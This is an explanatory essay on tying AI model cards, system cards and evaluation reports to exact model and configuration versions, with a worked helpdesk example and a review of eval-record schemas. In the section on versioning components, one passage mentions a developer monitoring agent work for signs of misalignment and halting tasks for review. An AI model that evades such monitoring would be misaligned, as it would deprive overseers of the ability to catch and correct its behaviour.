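# Linking model cards, system cards and evaluation reports so that reported AI results can be checked

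## The three kinds of document and what a reviewer needs from them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually publish documents about their models when they release them. A model card describes one trained model's version, intended uses, test results and limits. A system card describes a model and the system it is used in or, at some companies, sets out the safety case for a release. An evaluation report records what testers examined in one test or set of tests, how they did it, what they found and how uncertain the results are. Buyers, regulators and researchers rely on these documents because they can rarely inspect the systems themselves. Often none of the documents states exactly which model and settings produced a result, or whether users now get the same ones. One remedy is a traceability link, an explicit reference from one record to a fixed version of another, with a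 note of how the two relate.

A hypothetical broadband company wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions about bills, outages and contracts. A supplier offers one built on a language model that it rents from a developer. The supplier sends the developer's model card, its own system card and an evaluation report in which the assistant answered 870 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The buyer must find out whether that 87 percent holds for the product on offer. The supplier may have tested last spring's model, or tested the model without the filters that customers will meet, and the buyer could not detect either from the score alone.

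### Where the documents came from

The model card is the oldest of the formats with a clear starting point. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. The researchers were worried that developers of face-analysis and comment-moderation models had given users little warning about the groups for whom the models worked badly. Their template includes basic details, intended uses, evaluation data, results and caveats. Under "model version", developers state which version the card describes and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can tie a known bug to the right release. One of the two sample cards covers a toxic-comment classifier. Version 1 did poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better, so the researchers concluded that developers must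 update the card with each release. They conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

For the broadband company, such a card would cover only the rented model, not the supplier's own instructions, search tool and filters. Meta raised this problem in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), with the example of a single image classifier that may flag harmful posts in one product and help recommend posts in another. Its pilot system card covered Instagram feed ranking. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, sets out the design. An overview page shows a diagram of the components and the current version, and links to each component's model card. The design also includes a walk-through of one real input.

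The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, made the same distinction in *AI System Disclosures* (March 2024). It says model cards cover a model's performance and context, while system cards cover how an entire system, often several models working together, performs a task. The agency also found that developers filled in these formats very unevenly. Google, for example, had published a model card for PaLM 2 but no comparable document for Bard, the chat service that ran on it. The agency complained that readers struggle to tell deliberate vagueness from things the developer did not know.

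Evaluation reports vary more because their testers ask different questions. In *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), the AI Research Center (TAIRC), which analyses AI documentation and neither trains nor certifies large models, cites two 2025 reports from the US standards institute NIST. For one, NIST tested how well some AI systems generate text and how well others detect it. For the other, human testers used AI applications in set scenarios. An evaluation report can therefore cover a model alone or a whole application, and readers need to know which in order to use the result.

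### Why "system card" has more than one meaning

OpenAI adopted the term "system card" early, for something broader than Meta's component diagram. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's safety problems, then the company's measurements, its changes to the model and its product-level safeguards, such as monitoring and usage policies. In a comment quoted by NTIA, OpenAI said that a system's impact depends partly on factors beyond the model, including access controls and monitoring for abuse. If the "system" includes the company's own precautions, a document about it easily becomes an argument that those precautions are sufficient. By 2026 OpenAI was introducing its GPT-5.6 system card as a report on its work to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment.

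OpenAI distinguishes model cards from system cards by who controls the system around the model. It published the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) under that name because it was releasing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and other people would build and maintain the systems around them. In line with this, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for a single image classifier alongside system cards and addenda for its larger releases.

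Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, covering capabilities, safeguards and deployment decisions, and assesses overall risk in separate reports that cover all its models. It uses these labels loosely. Almost everything listed on the *Model cards* page of its developer documentation is a system card, and Anthropic (2026) summarizes the same material on its transparency hub under the heading "Model Report".

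A reviewer can therefore infer little from a title. TAIRC concludes that whoever writes a system card must state what counts as the system. The broadband company should ask its supplier whether the card covers the search tool and the filters, or only the developer's safety work on the underlying model.

### What the buyer has to identify

A *snapshot*, also called a checkpoint, is a fixed saved state of a model's weights. Developers save many snapshots during training, and one document can report results from several of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Several scores on biological and chemical risk come from an earlier, "helpful-only" snapshot without safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous questions would appear less capable than it is.

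An *alias* is a product or API name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. (An API is the interface through which one company's software calls another's.) The supplier's software requests "assist-latest" from the developer. In March, that name pointed to the March snapshot. In June, the developer pointed it to a newer one, so the helpdesk assistant changed even though neither the supplier nor the buyer had done anything.

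Customers get the *deployed configuration*, which is the snapshot plus everything else that shapes the answers. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation), tools, filters, settings and serving software. Some products, including OpenAI's GPT-5, also have a router that decides which of several models answers. In the purchase, the deployed configuration might be the June snapshot with a prompt about tone, a search tool for the company's help pages and a filter on questions about account security.

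Two configurations can have the same weights and still behave differently. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for the 5.2 versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Ordinary settings also affect results. When OpenAI ran gpt-oss-120b without tools on the 2025 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scored 50.4 percent at the low reasoning setting and 92.5 percent at the high one. A buyer who knew only the model's name could not tell which score to expect.

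People often confuse two pieces of software that sit between a test question and the model. The *harness* feeds test items to the model and scores the answers. The supplier's harness is a script that submits the 1,000 questions and marks an answer correct if it contains an expected phrase. The *scaffold* lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. The supplier's scaffold lets the assistant look up an outage, read the results and search again before replying. Customers use the scaffold every day but never use the harness. Either can change a score. At the high setting, gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9 percent without tools and 19.0 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

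Finally, a *run record* is the machine-readable log of one evaluation run, with the settings and, ideally, every prompt, answer and score. For the helpdesk test, it would be a file of 1,000 rows under a header that gives the snapshot, the date and the settings. The buyer could read the 130 failures. If 90 of them concern contract cancellations, the assistant is a much worse purchase for a company with many cancelling customers than a buyer would infer from the 87 percent score. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, a companion essay by TAIRC, makes a similar point and proposes that a run record must include any field whose deletion could lead a reasonable reader to a different conclusion.

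### Three questions about one score

"Can we trust the 870?" combines three questions. The first is whether someone can repeat the run with the same snapshot, questions, settings and harness and get about the same score. The second is whether an independent test, with its own questions and scoring, reaches the same result. The third is applicability, which is whether a result obtained on one configuration also holds for another, here the one the supplier will actually deploy. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to either of the others.

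Suppose the supplier hands over everything, and the buyer reruns the test on the exact configuration it would buy. The assistant answers 868 of 1,000 questions correctly, close to the supplier's 87%. The result is reproducible, and the tested system matches the deployed one. Then an outside laboratory writes 1,000 new questions of the same kind, has people grade the answers, and counts only 780 as correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap between the laboratory's score and the supplier's, because the standard error of the difference is √(0.87 × 0.13/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000), or about 1.7 percentage points. More likely, the supplier's harness was too lenient and gave credit whenever the expected phrase appeared, even if the answer was otherwise wrong. Rerunning the test would not reveal this mistake, because the same harness would repeat it.

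Now suppose the supplier tested the live product but kept only the total, so nobody can repeat that run. If the laboratory tests the same live product with its own questions and gets 865, the buyer still has decent grounds for relying on the figure.

In another version of the example, repeating the run gives the same result and the laboratory agrees, but both used the assistant from before the supplier added the account-security filter. The filter blocks 60 of the original questions, 55 of which the assistant had answered correctly, so the product for sale scores 815. The buyer would be misled even though every tester worked carefully. TAIRC warns of this problem when it says that a reproducible study may be "poorly matched to the intended deployment".

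Developers sometimes address openly whether their test results apply to the systems they deploy. OpenAI tested its GPT-Live-1 voice models with the ability to hand harder work to other models, because it deploys them that way. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats most safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model in a setting that uses more computation per answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could change the risk. The card adds that results come from an offline setting except where noted. Readers have to trust that the results are good proxies, but they know what OpenAI is assuming and could test it.

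### Separate records or one long document

TAIRC proposes keeping the model, the system and the evaluation as distinct units and joining them through "explicit, versioned references". In the model card, the developer identifies the exact release. In the system card, the supplier lists the model releases and other components that make up the configuration. In the evaluation report, the testers cite the precise version of the model or system they tested and preserve the protocol. Each record has a date, an owner, a revision history and a statement of what changed. When one record changes materially, the references show which others need review.

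Under this scheme, the helpdesk's evaluation report would cite version 4 of the supplier's system card, which would list the March snapshot and no account-security filter. When the supplier adds the filter, it issues version 5. The report still cites version 4, so the buyer can see that the 870 belongs to an earlier configuration and can ask for a new test or an argument that the old result still applies. Procope and colleagues had already linked system cards to the model cards beneath them, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to point to documentation of their datasets. TAIRC adds a separate record for the evaluation, tied to a version of the thing tested. It argues for the scheme from examples and reports no trial of it, so how much effort or money it would take in practice is an open question.

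The obvious objection to three sets of records is that they duplicate material, need more upkeep and give readers more places to get lost, while one comprehensive report is easier to publish and navigate. TAIRC accepts this as reasonable. A supplier that cannot keep one card current is unlikely to keep three current. Procope and colleagues named maintenance as a main challenge for even a single system card, because teams keep retraining and replacing the component models and people update the documents largely by hand.

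A single document can work, provided that readers can separate what it says about the model, the configuration and the test. Otherwise a change to one part can invalidate another without anyone noticing. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 goes some way towards this. It runs to more than 200 pages, and the company undertakes to make clear throughout which of the two configurations it evaluated, so a reader can at least sort the results by product. Revisions are harder to handle. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 card on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards in the API, and dated the change. A reader with an earlier copy needs to know whether the test results predate those safeguards, and a date on the whole document cannot settle that. The helpdesk supplier could reasonably send one PDF, as long as it gives separate versions for the model, the configuration and the test.

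## Naming the exact model and system tested

Separate version labels are useful only if each keeps referring to the same thing. Testers therefore first have to give the model, and then the whole configuration, an identifier that nobody can reassign without readers noticing. For the model, they can choose among a marketing name, an API alias, a dated snapshot name, a repository commit and a content hash.

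### Kinds of identifier

A developer can sell several successive models under one marketing name, which is the name buyers know and the natural heading for a document. In October 2025 OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, both named GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI reported that the update had cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent, so a reader who knew only the name could have been badly wrong about how the model would respond. Dating the version tested removes much of this ambiguity. In its card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI (2026) ties the evaluations to the version it shipped on February 26. It updated the model on March 16 without renaming it, so readers need the date to tell which version the evaluations cover.

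An API alias is a poor label for a test result because the model behind it can change, which lets customers get improvements without editing their software. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots behind `chat-latest` on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so tests in September and December would cover different models. An alias does little harm if the tester also records which snapshot it pointed to that day. OpenAI made this easy in January 2026, when it moved `gpt-realtime-mini` from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one and published the dated names of both.

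A dated snapshot name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, is short and readable and shows the model's age. However, API customers see only the model's outputs, so they rely on the provider's promise that the name still refers to the same weights.

The exact version of an open-weight model is easier to name because anyone can download the files. Developers usually publish them in an online repository that gives each saved version a commit ID. One commit covers the weights and the smaller files that ship with them, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. A tester who downloads the files without specifying a commit gets the newest version, which is no better than using an alias.

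A content hash of the weights does not depend on any repository or name, so two testers can compute it independently and check whether their files match. However, the hash only identifies the exact bytes of the weight files. Saving the same numbers in a different file format changes the hash even though the model is the same, while editing the tokenizer may change the model's answers without changing the hash of the weights. For a model such as gpt-oss-120b, it makes sense to record both the commit and the hash.

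Neither is much use to customers of an API-only model. The developer could publish a hash of the model's weights, but customers could not compute a hash to compare with it because they don't have the weights of the model answering their requests. A published hash would mainly help an auditor with access to the developer's files, or support a signed statement of the kind described in the section on connecting the records.

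### Providers' rules on snapshots and aliases

Readers cannot tell from the form of a model name whether it always refers to the same snapshot. In Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its model IDs starting with the Claude 4.6 generation and committed to keeping each ID on a single snapshot for its lifetime, with a new ID for any updated version. Current names such as `claude-fable-5-2` and `claude-opus-5-5` are also dateless. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that such names lead to the latest version, but the confusion is understandable because its older aliases did move. The 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Models overview* says this typically happened within a week of a new snapshot's release.

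One snapshot can also have several names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` in Anthropic's own API, `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon's Bedrock service and `claude-sonnet-4-5@20250929` on Google Cloud. A reviewer who compared only these strings would count three models. The record should still include the platform, because the software around the model may differ between platforms.

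OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". Its GPT-5 models had dated names in the API, as a user's list in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* shows. The *GPT-6 Astra* page, for OpenAI's newer flagship, lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra` under snapshots and aliases. A tester therefore has no more specific name to record and should at least add the date of the run. By contrast, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, so a tester can record the more specific name. Some OpenAI aliases cover more than model weights. OpenAI's *Models* catalog describes Daybreak Blue as an alias for general-purpose models with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity work, so OpenAI could change the models or the safeguards while keeping the same name.

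Google sorts the names of its Gemini models into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It advises most customers to build on a specific stable model, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, but promises only that stable models "usually don't change", a weaker commitment than Anthropic's. Google switches a "latest" name, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, to each new release after giving two weeks' notice by email, which doesn't help someone who reads an evaluation report a year later and never received the notice.

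Even under Anthropic's rule, a model ID leaves much of the deployed configuration unidentified. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed under an ID but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. It warns that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behavior, and tells customers who notice an unexpected difference that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

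### The other parts that need versions

The **system prompt** is the easiest part to change because it requires no retraining. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, 2026, to make its default personality more conversational. The model's name stayed the same. A change like this could raise or lower the helpdesk assistant's score. The supplier's harness checks for an expected phrase, and a chattier assistant might lose the point by paraphrasing it, or write so much that it includes the phrase by chance. The supplier needs to keep the full text of each version because changing even one sentence can affect the score.

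A **safeguard classifier** is a separate model that blocks or redirects requests or answers it classifies as risky. Developers can make it stricter by lowering the threshold at which it intervenes. The product then does better on tests of harmful requests but worse on innocent questions that resemble them, so both the classifier and its threshold need version identifiers. Other safeguards act during a task. For example, OpenAI monitors certain agent work by GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment, and a check can stop the conversation for review. A test harness would probably count a stopped task as a failure, even if the model could have finished it.

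A model's tools can change while its name stays the same. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, an editing space for documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Anyone who had tested the models' editing in canvas could no longer repeat the test on the same product. In November the company handled a similar case better. It combined several existing models with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources, and gave the combinations their own names, such as `gpt-6.2-sol-healthcare`. Buyers can therefore see that a score for `gpt-6.2-sol` may not apply to the healthcare version.

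**Retrieval data** means the documents that a search tool draws on. If the broadband company raises its cancellation fee in April and edits the help page, the assistant will give the new fee, and a harness with the March answer key will mark it wrong. The supplier can prevent this by keeping a dated copy of the pages with each test. A tester can't keep live web search results from changing, so they have to save what the search returned.

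**Reasoning effort** controls how long a model works before it answers, and users rarely see it change. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended setting by mistake and restored it on February 4. Between those dates, users who chose "Extended" got less thinking than they had in December. A tester who recorded only the model and the label could not explain a drop in January's scores.

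**Token limits** can also affect scores. If the tester caps the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, a model that reasons at length may reach the cap before it gives an answer. The harness then marks the question wrong, even though the model might have answered correctly with a higher cap.

**Numerical precision** is the number of bits used to store each weight. A provider can save memory by serving a copy with 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of the original 16. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but when two are nearly tied, their order may switch, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

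**Serving software** runs the model on the provider's chips. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked this software to make GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers. It stated that the weights had not changed, and users may have seen no difference in the answers. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' understanding of pictures, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Image scores from launch week may be lower than October scores for the same model names solely because of this bug. Smaller changes to the software can also matter. Foma (2026), an AI agent, summarized a forum user's test but did not rerun it. In that test, changing one serving component reportedly led a model with the same weights to send a command to the wrong network port.

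### GPT-5 and its router

The remaining component is the **router**, and OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limits, a smaller "mini" version of each model takes over. OpenAI kept training the router on live signals, including how often users switched models by hand, so it intended the router to keep changing.

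In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI labeled the models separately and focused its evaluations on the main fast model, `gpt-5-main`, and the main reasoning model, `gpt-5-thinking`. It put results for the other models in an appendix. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* uses the card as an example of a document that describes a routed system but mainly evaluates particular models within it. This approach was reasonable because a score for one fixed model is much easier to interpret and repeat. But people who used ChatGPT in its default mode got a mixture of models, and the quality of that mixture cannot be determined from two separate scores.

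For example, suppose the fast model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the reasoning model answers the same 800 and another 150. The router sends 300 questions to the reasoning model. If it picks them at random, they include about 45 of those 150, and the product scores about 845. If they include all 150, the product scores 950, and if they include none, it scores 800. Both models, their snapshots and the share of questions sent to each are the same in all three cases.

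GPT-5's routing changed soon after launch. Within a week, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab has studied routing, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of the same query to different models, though he could not confirm it. In September, OpenAI began testing a rule for sensitive conversations. The system might move them to a reasoning model, one message at a time, according to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced on the developer Simon Willison's blog (2025). On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and began sending these conversations to that model instead. A test of how "GPT-5" treats a distressed user could therefore have reached different models in September and October. In December, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI stopped automatically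 switching users of its free and Go plans to a reasoning model, though they could still select one.

OpenAI ran GPT-5's headline benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent on the AIME 2025 problems at that setting, so a user who typed the same problems into ChatGPT might have got a lower score.

OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-5.1. The *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* gives safety results for the two models in its title, while a third option, GPT-5.1 Auto, routes each query to one of them. Willison (2025) noted that Auto was not available through the API. An outside laboratory that wanted to test the routed product had to use ChatGPT, where it had less control over the settings. The most valuable thing to record in such a test is which model answered each question,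 because a reader can then separate the router's mistakes from the models', even without knowing how the router works.

### A manifest for the helpdesk assistant

A *system manifest* lists every component of a configuration and its version. The helpdesk supplier could write one for the configuration it tested in March and another for the product it sells after adding the account-security filter.

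| Component | Tested in March | On sale with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | assist-2026-03-12 | assist-2026-03-12 |
| System prompt | prompt 7 | prompt 7 |
| Router | none | none |
| Supplier's safeguard classifier | none | account-security filter 1.0 |
| Tools | outage lookup 2.3, page search 1.8 | outage lookup 2.3, page search 1.8 |
| Help pages | copy of March 10, 2026 | copy of March 10, 2026 |
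| Reasoning effort and answer limit | medium, 2,000 tokens | medium, 2,000 tokens |
| Scaffold | commit 5e0b7d2 | commit 5e0b7d2 |
| Developer's filters, precision and serving software | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| **Composite identifier** | **helpdesk-a91c07** | **helpdesk-3fd2e8** |

The first row gives the dated snapshot, not the alias "assist-latest". To get the composite identifier, the supplier saves the nine component rows as a text file, always in the same order and format, and computes a content hash of the file. The first six characters of the hash are enough for a label. The whole label changes even though only one component differs between the columns.

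The label does not show how much the change matters, because correcting a comma in the system prompt would alter it as thoroughly as replacing the model. The buyer therefore also needs both manifests to find the row that differs. The supplier could instead string the version numbers together, which is easier to read but gets long. *Version Components (Code SHA, Data, Model, Config, Prompt)*, an undated guide to documenting high-risk AI systems for EU purposes, bases its composite identifier on the versions of the code, data, model, configuration and prompts. It also recommends attaching the identifier to every request and storing it in the log. The serving software should do this so that developers cannot forget. If a customer later complains about wrong advice on a contract, the supplier can look up exactly which configuration gave it.

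Suppliers have to decide how detailed the manifest should be. If the broadband company edits its help pages every day, a manifest that includes them produces a new identifier every day, and no test result will match the current product for more than a day. Leaving the pages out hides changes that can affect the answers. A reasonable compromise is to compute one identifier for the parts that change a few times a year and record the date of the help pages next to it.

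### Undisclosed components and per-user experiments

The weakest row in the helpdesk manifest is the one marked "not disclosed". If the developer tightens its own filters in May, the product changes, but the supplier's text file and the composite identifier stay the same. The identifier was meant to prevent such unnoticed changes. The supplier cannot fix this alone, but it can ask the developer for version numbers, even ones that conceal the details, and record the date of each test so that readers know which period a result comes from. Leaving the row out would be worse, because the buyer would then assume the list was complete.

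Sometimes there is no single deployed configuration to name. OpenAI bases its changes to default thinking times on "ongoing experiments". In October 2026 it told ChatGPT subscribers that some of them might see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in the default presets, while others would see GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Two colleagues with the same plan could select the same preset and get different models. An outside tester with one account sees one variant and may not know which. The developer would have to publish a manifest for each variant, with the share of users who get it, and log which variant produced each answer.

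An exact identifier can still give outsiders little information. OpenAI returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with some API responses to represent the backend configuration that the model ran on. OpenAI's guide to reproducible outputs advises developers to watch the code for changes, and says answers should be mostly identical when the fingerprint, the request settings and the seed (a number that fixes the random choices) all match. A user of OpenAI's developer forum tried to track model updates this way and described the result in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*. Four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo` returned one fingerprint three times and another once, and four requests to the dated name `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` gave the same split. OpenAI may well have known what the two codes stood for, but the user could not tell whether they marked a new model, a different group of servers or a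 trivial setting, and so could not decide whether an old test result still held.

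## Recording an evaluation run so that others can repeat it

The buyer knows from the manifest what the supplier tested in March. To repeat the test, the buyer also has to know which questions the supplier sent, in what words and with what settings, and how it decided whether an answer was correct. A run record holds this information. Testers can save most of it automatically while the test runs, but often cannot reconstruct it a year later.

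### What the record holds

In July 2026 a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union issued guidance for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network advises testers to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the provider, the commit of the evaluation code and all the settings. For the helpdesk test, a record along these lines might look like this:

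| Field | Entry for the March test |
|---|---|
| Configuration | helpdesk-a91c07 |
| Access route | developer's own API |
| Prompts | system prompt 7; each question sent alone, with no worked examples |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, one answer per question, medium reasoning effort, limit of 2,000 tokens |
| Harness | version 1.4, with commit ID and library versions |
| Questions | question set 3, with a content hash |
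| Scoring rule | correct if the answer contains the expected phrase |
| Failures and exclusions | 6 timeouts, counted as wrong; nothing excluded |
| Date and purpose | March 16, 2026; final run, after two trials on other questions |
| Per-item file | 1,000 rows with prompt, answer, expected phrase and score |

Omitting even the entries that look like clerical detail has led people to wrong conclusions. The best-known case involves LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Testers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 percent for the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the use of different harnesses. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) more specifically attributes it to the prompt templates and the way each program extracted an answer from the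 model's output. Both papers attribute the lower score to a program called lm-evaluation-harness, but *Every Eval Ever* attributes the higher one to HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, and *Rollout Cards* attributes it to evaluation code from Berkeley. Recording the harness's name and version with every copy of the score would have prevented this disagreement.

The wording of the prompt can make an even bigger difference. Masters and colleagues cite a gap of up to 24.6 points on MMLU between the best and worst prompt templates for the Mistral and Mixtral models. The record therefore needs to include the exact text that the harness sent, because a description such as "standard prompt" doesn't help someone repeat the run.

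Readers can also misinterpret a score if they don't know its unit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers add up the model's prediction losses over the whole text (L), divide by the number of units (N), and compute e^(L/N). Some count tokens as the units and others count words. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, according to Batzner and colleagues, although its predictions are the same. Researchers use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Anyone who compared 5.47 for the original model in one paper with 8.79 for the compressed model in another would wrongly conclude that compression had done serious damage. There is no fixed conversion between the two units, because models split words into different numbers of tokens. For OPT-6.7B, switching from tokens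 to words raises perplexity only from 10.86 to 12.29.

Excluding unanswered problems can change a comparison when systems fail to answer at different rates. Two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, ran on the same GPT-4o snapshot and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 problems, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 percentage points if the missing fixes count as failures and by 13.3 if the tester leaves them out. Counting them as failures seems fairer for measuring what a customer would get, but a reader can adjust for the rule only if the tester has stated it.

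For an agent, the record must also identify the scaffold. Batzner and colleagues collected results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2 percent with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2 percent with Claude Code and 51.1 percent with CORE-Agent, so which model scores higher depends on the scaffold.

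### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever to store results from any source in one format. It has a schema (a fixed list of fields and permitted values), programs that convert the logs of three common harnesses, and a public database. The team collected structured comments from about 40 researchers. The team added a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and other testers could be expected to supply it in future.

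Each record covers one run and has five blocks:

- **Source metadata** covers who produced the result, whether they also developed the model, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model information** gives the model's name and the access route, which is either a hosted API or a program on the tester's own machines, with its version.
- **General configuration** holds settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the stop sequences (strings that end an answer).
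- **Evaluation results** has one entry per metric, with its range, its uncertainty and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test and poor on a coding test.
- **Instance-level data** covers the individual test items and is optional.

The item data go into a separate file with one line per question. Each line can hold the prompt, the model's output, the correct answer and the score, and for an agent, the full sequence of tool calls. The main record gives the file's location, checksum and number of lines, so a reader can tell if someone has altered or shortened the file. Because the files are separate, a tester who cannot release the outputs can still publish the summary.

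Every run also gets its own random number, because the supplier's composite identifier is always the same for the same components. The supplier could test helpdesk-a91c07 twice with identical settings, get 870 and then 862, and should keep both results. The team chose random numbers because it did not want to assume that any fixed set of settings identifies an evaluation. The database can therefore hold contradictory results, such as the two LLaMA scores, each with its harness named. The drawback is that duplicates also stay in the database, and anyone who analyzes it has to find them.

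The most debatable choice was to accept partial records by making very few fields compulsory. Contributors must give the date they created the record, but not the date of the run. If they don't know the temperature, they leave it out, and the record shows that it is missing. A default value would be worse, because readers might take it for the setting the tester used.

The database shows how much testers usually leave out. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results in 31 reporting formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The inference platform, meaning the service through which the tester reached the model, was missing or marked unknown in 98 percent of the rows. Results collected from research papers through the site alphaXiv made up 71 percent of the runs, so they weigh heavily in that figure. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the average fill rates are less bleak,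 though still low for the settings:

| Field | Average share of rows filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |

These rates describe what testers published, and some testers probably have the missing settings in private logs. A filled field is not always useful, though. The team's list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, so the true number of models in the database must be lower than 22,235.

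Batzner and colleagues estimated that repeating all the runs to fill the gaps would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices. They assumed 1,000 short questions per benchmark and left out agent tests, which cost far more.

### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

To see whether such records help in practice, the team reran three open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. It converted HELM's published results and its own to the new format and compared the scores question by question. It matched questions by a hash of each prompt together with its correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

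All three failures came from Entity-Matching, in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. The two sets of 1,000 questions had the same ID numbers but no questions in common. HELM's code merges two tables of products, picks rows with a fixed random seed and numbers them in order. A newer version of pandas, the data library that merges the tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different products. The team confirmed this by running HELM with both versions of pandas. A reviewer who matched the questions by ID would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing. This is a strong argument for hashing each item and for recording library versions, which few people would think of as part of a test.

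On a reasoning benchmark called SyntheticReasoning-Natural, Pythia's scores in the rerun differed from HELM's published results, even though the questions matched. All the published answers were empty and scored zero, while in the rerun the model gave real answers and got some of them right. The recipe set the harness to stop at the first line break, and every answer in the original run began with one, so the harness cut the whole answer. HELM had apparently sent the original requests through a hosting company, Together.ai, because nobody had specified an access route, while the rerun used software on the team's own machines. The published zero therefore reflected how the model was served more than how well it reasoned. The team could see the empty answers in the converted records, but had to go back to HELM's own files and source code to find the cause.

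WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, showed 92 to 93 percent agreement for all three models. Its recipe uses a temperature of 1.0, so the model picks its words partly at random and some disagreement is normal. The recipe also specifies five answers per question, but HELM's published file records only one.

A few smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. The team suspected the serving software but could not separate its effect from that of a different checkpoint, numerical precision or tokenizer. These were small models answering single questions, and anyone could download the weights. A reviewer would have less information for explaining such differences if the model were available only through an API.

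### Why the same settings can give different outputs

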